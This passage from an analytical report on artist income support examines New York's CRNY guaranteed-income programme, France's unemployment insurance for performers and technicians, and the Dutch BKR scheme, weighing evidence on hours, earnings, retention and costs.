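Applications opened in February 2022, and 22,620 people applied. Applicants had to live in New York State, practise an art and have a household income below the Self-Sufficiency Standard, an estimate of what a household needs to cover basic costs where it lives. In some rural areas this is under $30,000 a year for a single adult, while in parts of New York City it is over $100,000 for a single parent with two children. CRNY defined artists broadly, including people who pass on cultural traditions or organise community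 art, but not wedding photographers. Nobody judged the quality of the work. Writing in Nonprofit Quarterly, a programme staff member recalls a Grammy-nominated musician who had earned too little in 2021 to have to file a federal tax return.

CRNY gave some applicants better odds in the lottery by entering their names more than once if they belonged to groups it considered disadvantaged, including people of colour, disabled people, immigrants, carers and rural residents. It also guaranteed a place to at least one artist from every county. The artists picked in the lottery then had to prove their income, residence and artistic practice. Around 400 never sent any documents, and CRNY filled the open places with 452 people from a waiting list.

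Most of the control group never went through these checks, so it probably includes some people who would have failed them. Applicants who understated their income would raise the control group's average earnings, and those who barely practised an art would lower its average arts hours. Fewer than 8% of applicants failed the checks, so the effect is probably small.

### How the researchers reweighted the survey

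The lottery favoured some applicants, so recipients differed from the control group. Among survey respondents, 12.6% of recipients lived in rural areas, compared with 5.3% of the control group. A direct comparison would therefore have mixed the effect of the money with the effect of living in a rural area.

Noonan and Woronkowicz corrected for this with two sets of weights. They first used application details, such as age, art form, home area and receipt of public benefits, to estimate each applicant's chance of answering the survey. If one in four applicants with similar details answered, each of those respondents counted as four. They then estimated each respondent's chance of receiving the payment and gave more weight to recipients who had been unlikely to get it and to control group members who had been likely to. After weighting, the rural shares were 5.6% and 5.4%, and most of the other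 recorded differences had nearly disappeared. The results therefore describe the payment's effect on a typical applicant, although actual recipients were more often rural, disabled or caring for someone.

Weights can correct only for characteristics that researchers have recorded, and these did not include hours or earnings before the programme. This matters because only 55.8% of recipients and 23.3% of the control group answered the survey. Recipients who had used the money to make a lot of art may have been keener to reply, which would exaggerate the effect. But unsuccessful applicants who had since given up art may have ignored the survey, which would hide part of the effect.

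Among those who answered, recipients averaged about 23.2 hours of arts work a week and the control group 19.4. This difference would disappear if the recipients who did not answer averaged about 14.4 hours, nearly nine fewer than those who did, or if the control group members who did not answer averaged 24.4 hours, five more than those who did. Gaps that large are unlikely, but a gap of two hours is quite possible, and in the control group it would raise or lower the estimate by about an hour and a half.

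### Hours of work

The survey reached recipients in the last month of their payments. The table shows the control group's averages and the payment's estimated effects.

| | Control group | Effect of the payment | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did any arts work in the past year | 93.8% | +3.2 points | yes |
| Did any non-arts work in the past year | 71.7% | −5.0 points | yes |
| Weekly hours of arts work | 19.4 | +3.9 | yes |
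| Weekly hours of arts-related work | 9.7 | +0.6 | no |
| Weekly hours of non-arts work | 15.3 | −2.4 | yes |
| Annual earnings from arts work | $22,825 | −$7,291 | no |
| Annual earnings from arts-related work | $8,248 | −$621 | no |
| Annual earnings from non-arts work | $13,760 | −$3,680 | yes |
| Total annual earnings | $44,833 | −$11,591 | no |

The payment raised arts hours by a fifth and cut non-arts hours by about a sixth. It also reduced the share of artists who had done no arts work in the past year from 6.2% to 3%. In total, recipients worked about two more hours a week. When Noonan and Woronkowicz repeated the analysis with three other statistical methods, the increase ranged from half an hour to 1.3 hours. They take the results as support for Throsby's work-preference model, since recipients did not use the money to work less.

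However, the response was small for a payment of about $231 a week. The control group earned about $17 an hour from non-arts work, so a recipient could have given up 13 hours of it a week without losing income. On average, recipients gave up 2.4 hours. Some worked fewer than 13 hours a week outside the arts, but the strong version of Throsby's model, in which artists make as much art as they can afford to, still predicts a much larger shift.

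Recipients may also have overstated their arts hours, as Noonan and Woronkowicz acknowledge. The survey's timing is a smaller problem. It asked about the past month, and the control group answered between November and early January, while some recipients answered as late as April. Seasonal changes in work, which are common for musicians, could therefore affect the comparison.

The effects were similar across most groups of artists, including those in design, film, media and music, which Noonan and Woronkowicz class as the more commercial art forms. Some of these fields are among the most exposed to generative AI, but the survey did not measure whether anyone had lost work to it.

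### Earnings

According to the study's abstract, earnings from both arts and non-arts work fell. Only the fall in non-arts earnings is statistically significant. Arts earnings fell by an estimated $7,291 a year, but the margin of error runs from a loss of about $27,000 to a gain of about $12,400, so the estimate gives almost no indication of whether recipients earned less from art.

A few extreme answers explain why the range is so wide. Respondents could report their earnings by the week, month or year, so someone who entered $40,000 a year but marked it as weekly would appear to earn over $2 million. When Noonan and Woronkowicz capped arts earnings at $80,000 a year, the standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary, fell from $586,000 to about $23,500. The change in arts earnings was still not statistically significant. With so much less variation, a true fall of much more than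 $2,000 would probably have been detected, so the $7,291 estimate is very likely too large.

The estimate for total earnings has the same problem. Noonan and Woronkowicz note that the estimated fall of $11,591 is close to the $12,000 a year that the programme paid recipients, and suggest that artists cut their earnings until their income was back where it had been. But the margin of error runs from a loss of about $32,000 to a gain of about $9,000. In their later article for general readers, *We studied what happened when financially struggling artists received $1,000 a month*, they are more careful and write that they cannot confidently say the programme reduced total earnings by the estimated amount.

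The fall in non-arts earnings is more reliable, though its size is uncertain. Recipients gave up 2.4 hours a week and lost $3,680 a year, or about $30 an hour, when the average hour paid $17. Perhaps some left their better-paid jobs. The true loss may also have been nearer $2,100, which is what those hours would have earned at average pay and is well within the margin of error.

A second team, including Stephen Roll of Washington University in St. Louis, found no reduction in recipients' other income using survey data and payment card records, according to the Brown School's *Guaranteed income improved artists’ finances, innovation*. This conflicts with the fall in non-arts earnings. Card records do not depend on memory, but they can miss income that arrives in cash or in another account, so they do not settle whether other income fell.

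### Comparison with general cash trials

The best benchmark is a trial in Illinois and Texas that gave the same $1,000 a month to people on low incomes, who were not chosen for being artists. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less and spent most of the freed time on leisure, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*. In their 2026 revision, they estimate the reduction in work at one to two hours a week. The 19th (2024) reported that much of the decline was among people under 30, who were more likely to be seeking college places or job training. The revised paper finds no significant effect on degrees.

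Artists in New York seem to have worked two hours a week more, while recipients in the general trial in Illinois and Texas worked an hour or two less. But the New York study counted painting as arts work whether or not the picture sold, while the Illinois and Texas trial would count painting for pleasure as leisure. If only non-arts work counts, the artists cut their hours by 16%, compared with 5–6% for recipients in the general trial. New York's extra arts hours brought in no detectable extra income, so many of them were probably unpaid.

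Whether unpaid art should count as work depends on the scheme's purpose. It should count if the aim is to maintain the creative base, since an unpaid novelist is still writing. A finance ministry estimating lost tax revenue should look at earnings.

The general trial also gives good reason to doubt New York's $11,591 estimate. Recipients in Illinois and Texas earned about 16 cents less for every dollar they received. New York's estimate implies a drop of about 97 cents, six times as much. Artists may care less about money than other people do, but a difference that large more likely comes from bad data.

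Poor survey data can also make cash payments look better than they are. Corinth and Mayhew (2026) reviewed 122 American pilots for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*. In the 30 randomised trials that reported employment, payments raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points. In the four largest, they lowered it by 3.2 points. The trials lost an average of 37% of their participants before the final survey. New York's programme was larger than almost all of them, but its response rates were lower than the trials' average.

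Vivalt and colleagues followed up 96% of their participants and also had employers' records, which appear to show a bigger fall in work than the surveys do. New York's recipients may also have cut their non-arts work by more than they reported.

### Health, debt and caring

According to NASAA's summary, the programme's own impact study found that food insecurity was 19% lower among recipients, and severe anxiety and depression 29% lower. These are relative reductions, which can sound larger than they are. If 30% of the control group had severe symptoms, for example, a 29% reduction would leave about 21% of recipients with them. In Ireland, low mood fell by 15 percentage points from about 75%, a relative reduction of a fifth, although the Irish question covered much milder feelings.

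Recipients used 17% of the money to pay off debt, mainly credit cards and loans, according to early results reported in Pontone's *How Does Basic Income Impact Artists' Lives?* They also saved about $150 more a month and put nearly $140 towards rent and utilities. Debt, savings and housing together took up almost half of each payment. This helps to explain why recipients gave up so few hours of other work, since artists may sensibly pay off debt before working less.

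Many recipients also used the time and money to look after other people. Three-quarters of those with caring responsibilities reported a better work-life balance, according to YES! Magazine (2025). In Nonprofit Quarterly, the choreographer Sasha says she had expected the money to help with her art, but it let her care for her dying mother. Noonan and Woronkowicz suggest that extra arts hours sometimes meant artists who were ill or caring for someone could keep working at all.

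Roll and his co-authors found that recipients were more satisfied with the quality and impact of their work. As in Ireland, the artists were judging their own work.

New York compared the groups only once, at about 18 months, so it is unclear whether the improvement in mental health was still growing or had begun to fade. In the Illinois and Texas trial, recipients' wellbeing improved in the first year but fell back to the control group's level in the second and third, while Irish recipients still felt better than the control group after two years.

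### After the payments ended

Three months after each artist's last payment, the researchers invited the 1,315 recipients who had answered the first survey to take another. Of these, 944 did, or 40% of everyone who had enrolled. The researchers did not survey the control group again.

The follow-up had no control group, so it cannot show how much of the effect lasted. The arts were still recovering from the pandemic, and other artists' hours may have been changing too. The published results on hours and earnings all come from the first survey, and Woronkowicz and Noonan say it is an open question whether artists kept making more art. The Irish evidence has the same gap, so neither trial can show whether a temporary payment has lasting benefits.

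Some recipients presumably needed more paid work once the payments stopped. Roll argues that AI is reducing the number of jobs in graphic design, advertising and communications, which have often supported artists while they developed their own work. An artist who gave up such a job in 2022 might have struggled to find another in 2024, but the study did not test this.

### Why arts income rose in Ireland and not in New York

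Irish recipients earned more from art than their control group, by €303 or over €500 a month depending on which official figure is right. New York's recipients showed no such gain. One possible reason is that Ireland paid more and for longer, about €51,000 over three years compared with $18,000 in New York. Artists who expect three years of income can start projects that take time to earn money. Maura Cuffie-Peterson, CRNY's director of strategic initiatives, told Pontone that such programmes could do more good if they ran for longer. But Irish recipients' arts income was already higher than the control group's in 2023, the first full year, so the length of the scheme cannot be the whole explanation.

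The two schemes also selected different artists. New York required financial need and accepted people whose art brought in little or no money, while Ireland required proof of a professional practice and did not consider need. Extra hours of artistic work raise an artist's income only if someone pays for the results, which was more likely for an Irish musician with regular bookings than for a New Yorker who taught traditional dances to her neighbours. Poverty alone explains the difference in results less well, because more than half of Irish recipients were in enforced deprivation when the pilot began.

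Differences between the surveys may explain some of the gap between the Irish and New York results. Ireland surveyed almost everyone every six months and could adjust for differences between the groups at the start. New York surveyed people once, 18 months after payments began. Its margin of error for arts earnings is wide enough to include a gain as large as Ireland's, although the check with capped earnings makes a gain of that size unlikely.

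The Irish figure could also be too high, because some recipients may have counted the payment as income from art. If one in five did, the average would rise by about €280 a month, nearly all of the lower official estimate. Both trials found that artists spent more time on art, and the evidence for this is much stronger than the evidence that they earned more from it.

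## France's unemployment insurance for performers and technicians

About 138,000 people were on France's unemployment insurance for performers and technicians at the end of 2024, far more than received the Irish and New York payments. The scheme has run for decades, so researchers can follow careers over many years. They have found that most performers who qualify stay in the profession for a long time, and that unusually many work only slightly more than the 507 hours needed to qualify. Nobody knows how many would have left without the benefit, because everyone who meets the conditions gets it, so there is no control group.

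### How the benefit works

To qualify, an intermittent must work 507 hours within 12 months. Someone who works both as a technician (annex 8) and as a performer (annex 10) is covered by the annex in which she has more hours. Performers often earn a flat fee for each show, called a cachet. Unédic, the body through which unions and employers run French unemployment insurance, counts each fee as 12 hours, up to 28 fees a month. An actor paid only in such fees therefore needs 43 of them (516 hours) to qualify.

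Performers can also count a limited amount of teaching. In an example from *Intermittents du spectacle* (2017), a notice for claimants, a musician who has taught in a school for 250 hours may count 70 of them.

Once an intermittent qualifies, the public employment agency, France Travail, works out her daily benefit as the sum of three amounts:

daily benefit = A + B + C

A depends on the worker's pay during the 12 months, B depends on the hours worked, and C is a fixed sum. If one actor earns half as much per show as another and works the same hours, only her A is lower, so she gets more than half of the other's benefit. A minimum benefit also protects people on low pay. In July 2026 it was €44 a day for performers and €38 for technicians, according to Unédic's *Paramètres utiles* (2026).

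Performers and technicians can keep working while they claim, but they lose some days of benefit for each job. The number of days a performer loses in a month is her hours × 1.3 / 10, according to Live Tonight's commercial guide *Le calcul des indemnités*. She therefore loses about a day and a half of benefit for a single 12-hour fee. For a technician, the formula is hours × 1.4 / 8. In France Travail's example, a technician who works 24 hours in January loses four days.

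The first payment is smaller because the agency also deducts a seven-day wait and some days for holiday pay and past wages. In the same example, these deductions total another 13 days, leaving the technician with about two weeks of benefit for the month.

Performers and technicians can receive the benefit for at most 12 months after the end of the contract that qualified them for it, according to Unédic's *Allocataires après un CDD d'intermittent du spectacle*. When the 12 months end, France Travail checks whether they have worked enough hours to qualify again. If they have, they start another year, with a daily benefit that reflects their latest pay and hours. Otherwise the benefit normally stops, although a catch-up clause helps some people who fall short.

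### One actor's year

Suppose an actor performs 45 times a year for €200 a show. She qualified through last year's work, and the formula gives her a benefit of €52 a day. The table shows her income for the next 12 months if she works the same amount again. It assumes that the deduction for holiday pay removes five days of benefit, and it leaves out tax and social contributions.

| | Calculation | Result |
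|---|---|---|
| Hours credited | 45 × 12 | 540 |
| Earnings from shows | 45 × €200 | €9,000 |
| Days of benefit lost because of work | 540 × 1.3 / 10 | about 70 |
| Other days without benefit | 7 + 5 | 12 |
| Days with benefit | 365 − 70 − 12 | 283 |
| Benefit | 283 × €52 | about €14,700 |
| **Total income** | €9,000 + €14,700 | **about €23,700** |

More than 60% of her income comes from the insurance. Her benefit is close to the €16,900 a year that the Irish scheme pays, but unlike the Irish payment, it depends on her work. If she takes one more booking, she earns €200 and loses about €81 of benefit, so she keeps about €119. The extra hours and pay also slightly raise her daily benefit the next year.

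The threshold has a much larger effect. If she performs 42 times instead of 45, whether because a theatre has closed or because generated speech has replaced her dubbing work, she loses €600 in fees and fails the annual review. Unless she qualifies under the catch-up clause, she receives no benefit the following year. If she again performs 42 times, her income that year is €8,400, about a third of what it was.

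The scheme gives a performer a strong reason to reach 507 hours and a weaker reason to work many more. In terms of Throsby's model, the benefit works like a grant for artists above the threshold, but those below it, who may need it more, do not receive it.

### Who is on the scheme

The scheme's 138,000 claimants at the end of 2024 made up 4% of everyone on French unemployment insurance and accounted for 5% of its spending. Their average benefit was €57 a day after deductions, compared with €40 for all claimants. The monthly difference is much smaller because they work so often. Those who received a payment averaged €1,150 a month, compared with €1,040 for all paid claimants. In an average month of 2024, 82% of intermittents on the scheme did some work, so for most of them the benefit supplements a wage.

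Just over half of the claimants had mainly worked in live performance and a third in film, broadcasting or recorded music. Musicians and singers were the largest group at 23%, followed by actors at 17%. The annexes also cover some technicians in graphics, animation and visual effects, but not self-employed illustrators or authors. These technicians' trades resemble those where freelancers have lost work to image generators.

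Many people in the performing arts do not reach the threshold. About 274,000 people worked at least one hour as an intermittent in 2018, but only 127,000 received even a day of benefit under the annexes, according to *Trajectoires des intermittents du spectacle indemnisés* (Issehnane and Merchaoui, 2020), a study for the French culture ministry. Studies of claimants alone leave out the other 147,000, who include not only people who did a single job out of curiosity but also performers who were trying to make a living and got too few contracts.

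The number of people working as intermittents fell by 2.3% in 2024 but was still 24.7% higher than in 2010 (France Travail, 2025). These annual totals cannot show whether AI contributed to the fall, because they combine stage work with recorded work.

### What happened when the rules changed

France has tightened the threshold once and loosened it once since 2000. Before 2004, intermittents had 12 months to work the required 507 hours. A reform that unions and employers negotiated in 2003 cut this to 10 months for technicians and 10.5 months for performers. (Issehnane and Merchaoui reverse the two periods in their opening but give them correctly later, when explaining the rules.) The number of hours stayed the same, so the monthly average needed rose from about 42 hours to 48 for performers and 51 for technicians. Intermittents responded with strikes that forced the Avignon theatre festival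 to cancel its 2003 season.

The number of people who received benefit for at least one day in the year fell 7%, from 106,400 in 2003 to 98,700 in 2006. The effect may have been larger, because the number had grown 3% between 2002 and 2003. Three more years of growth at that rate would have brought it to about 116,000, and the 2006 figure is about 15% below that, though one year's growth is a weak basis for a projection.

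The combined total for annexes 8 and 10 is a better measure than the figures for performers alone, which overstate the decline. Annex 10 lost 16% of its claimants in 2004, 13% in 2005 and 6% in 2006, or almost a third in all. But some of these were technicians in live performance, such as sound engineers and stage managers, whom the same negotiators moved to annex 8 in 2004. The number of claimants in annex 8 rose by 28% that year.

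The total also doesn't show what happened to those who lost the benefit, who may have left the performing arts or carried on with fewer hours and a second job. An official review from 2008, available on Vie publique, the government's public information site, concluded that claimants' situation had not worsened between 2003 and 2007 despite the drop in 2004. But that conclusion covers only people who still qualified, and a stricter threshold keeps those with the most work on the benefit.

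Numbers began to rise again after 2006, with the stricter rules still in force, and reached 114,400 in 2015. Some intermittents probably found the extra hours the rules required, and the sector was also growing. According to the 2008 review, the output of cultural, leisure and sports activities had risen by more than 70% since 1995, but the number of people looking for work there had grown faster. Each person was therefore working fewer hours on shorter contracts. This fits Menger's argument that companies in the arts rely on a large reserve of people whom they employ only occasionally.

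In 2016 the government restored the 12-month period for both groups. It also replaced a fixed stock of 243 days of benefit with payments that last until the annual review. Syndeac (2014), an association of performing arts employers, had helped design and cost a similar alternative that also capped combined monthly wages and benefit. If the benefits make short contracts easier to offer, one would expect employers in the sector to support making them more generous, as Syndeac did.

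The number of performers on benefit rose by 9% between 2016 and 2017, and the total for both groups by about 5%. Part of the increase for performers again came from a change of category, because film and television directors now counted as artists instead of technicians. In the year-end counts by Pôle emploi (now France Travail), annex 10 gained 4,047 people and annex 8 lost 1,303. Even if all 1,303 were directors who moved to annex 10, annex 10 would still have grown by 2,744 people, or 6%, without them.

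The change lengthened the reference period by two months for technicians and by one and a half for performers. If this had been the main cause of the growth, the number of technicians should have risen at least as fast as the number of performers, but it fell. Either a great many directors changed annex or something else was increasing the number of performers.

A comparison with the earlier trend also suggests a modest effect. The total grew by about 1.7% a year between 2006 and 2015. At that pace it would have reached about 118,000 in 2017, but the actual figure was 122,500. The difference of roughly 4,000 people reflects the reform and everything else that changed in those two years. In an Assemblée nationale document, members of parliament later cited an Unédic estimate of 7,000 more claimants since the agreement took effect, and lower benefits for high earners, but the estimate of additional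 claimants does not subtract any trend.

Both reforms changed the number of people on the scheme in the expected direction, by between a few per cent and 15%. The number of working performers, which is what matters for retention, may not have changed with it. Performers can keep working after losing the benefit, including those who later regain it.

### Careers from 2005 to 2015

Issehnane and Merchaoui studied retention more directly. They reconstructed the working lives of all 71,092 intermittents who qualified for benefit and received it in 2010, of whom 36,872 were performers, from January 2005 to December 2015. For each month they recorded whether a person worked as a performer, as a technician, outside the annexes or not at all, and whether the hours were above or below the median. They then used a statistical method to group similar sequences into six types of career.

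| Type of career | Performers | Technicians |
|---|---|---|
| Established: regular work and long hours throughout | 31% | 30% |
| Stable: regular work with somewhat shorter hours | 27% | 19% |
| Entrants: arrived during the period and stayed | 14% | 9% |
| Leavers: worked intensively at first, then less or not at all | 14% | 11% |
| Brief: a short spell in the sector | 8% | 17% |
| Mixed: often combined performing and technical jobs | 6% | 14% |

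The study's headline figure is the 31% of performers with established careers, but the stable group also worked throughout the 11 years. Together the two groups make up 58% of performers. The established group averaged 65 hours of performing a month and the stable group 55. These are paid hours under contract, so they exclude unpaid work such as an actor's preparation or a musician's daily practice.

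The 8% of performers with brief careers worked in the sector in an average of 33 of the 132 months, averaging 23 hours in each month they worked. Their activity peaked shortly before they qualified in 2010. At that point they had an average of 515 hours, only eight more than they needed, while established performers had 653. Some in the brief group seem to have pushed to reach the threshold once and then failed to reach it again.

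About a fifth of the performers in this group of leavers were aged 55 or over in 2010, so some retired rather than abandoning the arts in mid-career. More than half of the group still appeared in the records at some point in 2015.

Performers under 30 were 19 percentage points less likely than those in their thirties to have an established career, with occupation, education and other characteristics held constant. Some of the under-30s had only just started and could not have worked for 11 years. Actors and dancers were more likely than musicians to be in the established group.

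These performers did little salaried work outside the arts. On average they spent 72% of months in performing jobs and 22% without any recorded work, while established performers spent only about one month in 132 in jobs outside the annexes. Among New York's low-income artists, by contrast, more than 70% of the control group had done non-arts work in the past year. One explanation is Menger's view that special insurance takes the place of a second job. Another is that someone with a steady office job would rarely manage 507 hours of performing, and so would not be in the French sample. The records also omit self-employment.

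French retention looks high because the sample includes only people who qualified in 2010. It leaves out anyone who tried to qualify and failed, and anyone the 2003 reform had already pushed out for good. To measure retention in the sense of the Irish trial, researchers would have to follow everyone who took a first performing job in a given year and compare them with a similar group without the benefit.

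### Why so many people work just over 507 hours

People just below the threshold are not a valid comparison group for those just above it, because people in France can evidently choose which side they end up on. If they couldn't, people with 500 hours would resemble people with 510, except that only the second group gets the benefit, and a gap in their later careers could be attributed to the money.

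Hélène Benghalem studied the threshold in her doctoral thesis, *Essays on Labor Market Effets of Unemployment Insurance Design* (2019). Under the 10-month rules that applied until 2016, far more intermittents had just over 507 hours than just under. If hours depended only on the work available, the numbers would change gradually, so people close to the threshold were finding, arranging or declaring a few more hours to qualify. Those who ended up just below it probably had fewer contacts, worse luck or less interest in staying, and would have been more likely to leave the arts anyway.

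An earlier conference draft, *Strategic bunching at eligibility notches* (Benghalem 2017), compares the French with Belgian residents who also worked in France but could not claim under the French annexes. The Belgians' hours show no cluster at 507, so the cluster is unlikely to come from the usual length of theatre seasons or film shoots, which would affect both groups.

The Belgians are a poor guide to how much French intermittents would work without the scheme, because there were only a few hundred of them in a typical year, most worked few hours in France, and the French data do not include their jobs at home. Benghalem's draft used them to estimate the size of the response and the cost, but Benghalem marked it as work in progress and asked readers not to cite it. Its figures were much larger than those in the thesis two years later, which is the better source for numbers.

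According to the thesis, a 10% rise in the reward for an hour's work would lead intermittents to work about 2.7% more hours, a modest response compared with the 4.5% that Robinson and Montgomery found among American artists. The cluster is still large because the reward at the threshold is so large. In the example above, the 43rd booking pays €200 and secures a year of benefit worth more than €14,000, so even a person who cares little about money would try hard to get it.

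Benghalem calculates that this behaviour accounts for 27% of the scheme's annual deficit, because the extra claimants receive more in benefits than their extra hours add in contributions. If the deficit is about €1 billion, that is about €270 million a year.

Records of declared hours do not show whether the extra hours added to cultural production. An actor who accepts a tour of village halls to reach 507 hours gives performances that would not otherwise have happened. A producer who declares two days of rehearsal that never took place adds nothing, and an employer who spreads work among several people so that each qualifies only changes who does it.

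Under the 2016 rules, the reference period is 12 months, so a newcomer's first jobs stop counting a year after she started. Benghalem found that many newcomers reach 507 hours exactly one year after their first job, just before they would begin to lose those early hours. This response was about twice as strong as the one at the old threshold. The rule may help newcomers by pushing them to establish themselves quickly, or it may mainly reward those who understand how it works.

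### Output and wellbeing

French administrators collect only the contracts, hours and wages they need to calculate benefits, so they have no equivalent of Ireland's six-monthly survey. These records are more reliable than people's recollections and include almost everyone on the scheme, but they contain no information about the works produced, their audiences or their quality.

The records leave out most of the time that the benefit pays for. A choreographer who spends two months developing a piece without a contract appears as unemployed, and her piece enters the data only when a theatre books it. If the scheme's main contribution to culture is to give performers paid time to prepare, hours under contract are a poor measure of it. The growth in the sector's output since 1995 is also a poor measure, because the output figures include sport and leisure and the growth has many other causes.

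The evidence on wellbeing comes mostly from interviews. Casse (2020), in *The art of managing the intermittent artist status in France*, interviewed four artists in the south of France, each of whom had developed an elaborate way of organising a career around the scheme. Four people cannot represent 138,000, but their accounts suggest a burden that the Irish payment doesn't impose, because intermittents have to track their hours all year and plan their bookings around the date of their next review.

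The annual review could plausibly cause considerable anxiety, especially for performers who reach it with barely enough hours. Whether the benefit relieves more worry than the review creates is an open question, which is surprising given the large body of social science on the scheme since the 1990s, much of it published after the conflict of 2003. Julhe and Salamero (2021) trace this research in an article on live performance. A yearly survey that asked claimants and intermittents who had narrowly failed to qualify the same wellbeing questions would be inexpensive. It would show how the two groups differ, but it could not prove cause and effect because intermittents cluster at the threshold.

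### The dispute over the deficit

The Court of Auditors, which checks French public spending, has criticised the scheme for years. The title of its 2012 report on the subject describes a continuing "dérive massive" (massive drift). The Court's main evidence is that intermittents received about €1 billion a year more in benefits than they and their employers paid in contributions.

In 2014 the scheme paid €1.334 billion to 114,900 people, according to France Travail's *Les allocataires indemnisés au titre des annexes 8 et 10 en 2014*, or about €11,600 each. If the scheme's deficit was still about €1 billion, contributions covered about a quarter of the cost.

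In the early 2010s, Unédic estimated that it would save about €320 million a year if intermittents came under the same rules as everyone else. This is much less than the deficit because performers and technicians would still be out of work between contracts, and ordinary unemployment insurance would pay many of them too. On these figures, about two-thirds of the deficit comes from the irregularity of the work and one-third from the special rules.

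Both figures can be right because they measure different things. The €1 billion fairly measures how much the rest of the economy contributes to the performing arts through unemployment insurance. The €320 million is a better estimate of what abolishing the annexes would save, though it is uncertain because it assumes that people would keep working as before. Some would leave the arts for regular jobs, which would raise the saving. Others might claim housing aid or minimum-income support, which would move the cost to another part of the state's budget.

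The unions reject the idea of a separate deficit. CGT du Spectacle, the main union in the sector, was among those that put their case to a French Sénat inquiry in the winter of 2013–14. They argue that unemployment insurance exists to move money from people with safe jobs to people with insecure ones, so any insecure trade, such as temporary agency work, will receive more than it pays in, just as drivers who have accidents receive more from their insurer than careful ones. In their view, calculating a balance for one occupation wrongly treats a shared fund as a collection of private ones.

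The comparison with car insurance is a good answer to the complaint that intermittents cost more than they pay. It is less convincing against Menger's argument that benefits between contracts partly subsidise employers. Drivers do not usually crash because they have insurance, but theatre and film companies can choose how long their contracts last. Menger (2017) argues in *Contingent High-Skilled Work and Flexible Labor Markets* that the scheme's accounts go out of balance as employers learn to use unemployment insurance strategically. For example, a television producer who knows that benefits will cover a technician's days off can hire her for three days a week instead of five.

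We don't know how much of the €1 billion goes to employers in this way, and the answer affects what other countries can learn from the French case. If most of the money gives performers time to prepare their work, it supports the creative workforce at a cost per person about a third lower than Ireland's gross payment, but if much of it replaces wages that companies would otherwise have paid, it does far less for culture.

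### The 2024 agreement and the 2026 talks

Unions and employers negotiate unemployment insurance rules every few years, and intermittents have often feared for the annexes. On 27 October 2023 all the unions and employers' organisations in film, broadcasting, music and live performance signed a joint agreement on annexes 8 and 10, according to Syndeac's *Négociation des annexes VIII et X de l'assurance chômage des intermittents* (2023). They passed it to the national federations, which represent the whole economy and have to fund it.

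The national agreement of 15 November 2024 left the annexes unchanged. It took effect on 1 January 2025 for four years, according to the Ministère de la Culture's *Mme Rachida Dati, ministre de la Culture, salue l'entrée en vigueur* (2024), and the minister welcomed the stability this gave intermittents. However, France Travail (2025) told claimants' representatives that some general rules would also apply to intermittents from 1 April 2025. Under one of these rules, the agency can treat people who turn down two offers of a permanent contract within 12 months as voluntarily unemployed.

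Negotiators met again in early 2026 to find savings. The talks ended on 25 February with a draft agreement that cut benefits for a different group, people who leave a permanent job by mutual agreement with their employer. Those under 55 would receive benefits for at most 15 months instead of 18. The CGT, the union confederation to which CGT du Spectacle belongs, estimated the savings at €700 million to €900 million. CGT's *Assurance chômage* (2026) calls the outcome a "victory" for intermittents and credits their protests. The union has an interest in that explanation, but the threshold, the formula and the annual review did survive the talks. Unédic's parameters for July 2026 still include the same three-part benefit.

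The scheme remains under pressure. Medef Gard, the employers' federation in the Gard region, put Unédic's debt at nearly €61 billion in 2026 (*Projet d'avenant assurance chômage ouvert à la signature*, 2026). The 2024 agreement runs until the end of 2028, when unions and employers will have to decide again how much of the cost of irregular work in the performing arts the rest of the workforce should bear.

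## Historical cases from Dutch artist incomes to file sharing

The Irish and New York trials followed artists for a few years at most, and neither began with a collapse in demand for their work. Three older cases provide some evidence on long-term support and on lost income. The Netherlands supported artists' incomes for most of the period from 1949 to 2011, long enough to show how such schemes grow and why governments end them. American musicians lost thousands of cinema jobs to sound film around 1930, and later won a fund, paid for by record companies, that hired musicians to play free concerts. US recorded music revenue fell by about half in the decade after 1999, yet the economist Joel Waldfogel found no fall in the quality of new music. The musicians' case most closely resembles losing work to generative AI, but the fund did very little for those who had lost their jobs.

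### The BKR: income in return for art

The BKR (Beeldende Kunstenaars Regeling, or Visual Artists' Scheme), Abbing's main example of a subsidy that attracts more artists, ran from 1949 to 1987 under the Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs. Artists had to hand in works or carry out commissions in return for income, according to Culture Press' *'Monument to BKR' shows how well an income scheme for artists can* (2021), in which a former chair of an artists' welfare fund reviews Fransje Kuyvenhoven's history of the scheme. Ons Erfdeel's *Nieuw beeldend kunstbeleid in Nederland* (1987), a sympathetic account, explains that an artist offered work to a regional committee. If the committee bought it, officials used a weekly norm to decide when she could next offer something. With a norm of 400 guilders, for example, a sale for 4,000 guilders would have to last her ten weeks.

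*Ons Erfdeel* puts the number of participants in 1983 at 3,500, slightly below Abbing's 3,800, and cites a forecast of 6,700 by 1990. *De vrije markt voor beeldende kunst* (Muskens and van Poppel, 1983) reports that the state was then spending 131 million guilders a year on the scheme (about €59 million). That is roughly 35,000 to 37,000 guilders per artist.

Muskens and van Poppel asked whether these artists could live from the market instead. They estimated that visual artists earned between 86 and 141 million guilders in 1980 from sales, commissions, fees and grants outside the BKR. The scheme was therefore about as large as the market it was supposed to supplement. Even the highest estimate averaged only 11,100 guilders for each of the country's 12,700 self-employed visual artists. At most 5% of them, or about 600 people, could live from their own work. Muskens and van Poppel concluded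 that it was an illusion to think BKR artists could support themselves by selling their work.

They also thought that the scheme distorted the market. In 1980 the average BKR purchase or commission brought an artist 4,700 guilders, compared with 1,500 for a sale or commission elsewhere. Some of this gap may reflect bigger works, since municipalities used the scheme to commission pieces such as a painted ceiling for the theatre in Groningen. But an artist who could get three times as much from a committee had little reason to look for private buyers. Artists with a benefit, a second job or a well-paid partner could sell their work for less than they needed to live on, which held prices down for the few who relied on sales. The Irish trial found no significant effect of this kind on commission prices.

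### What became of the works

Paying artists per work led to a great many works. At the 1980 price of 4,700 guilders a purchase, the 1983 budget would have paid for up to 28,000 purchases, or about eight per artist. The true number was probably lower, because prices may have risen by then and some of the money must have gone on administration.

Supporters and critics disagreed about where the art went. Ons Erfdeel argued in 1987 that nobody had ever proved the stories of cellars full of unwanted art. Culture Press, drawing on Kuyvenhoven's later research, describes a stream of works dumped more or less carelessly at the state art agency every year. I trust the later account more, because Kuyvenhoven did the research after the political fight was over.

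Municipalities set up lending libraries where residents could rent some of the art for a small fee, and the public collections gained early pieces by Karel Appel and Corneille, who later became famous. The director of one lending library, SBK Amsterdam, bought a large number of works from the state for one euro, and the library still lends them out. Municipalities have since disposed of most of the collections they built under the scheme, according to their national association, VNG (2006).

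### Why the BKR closed

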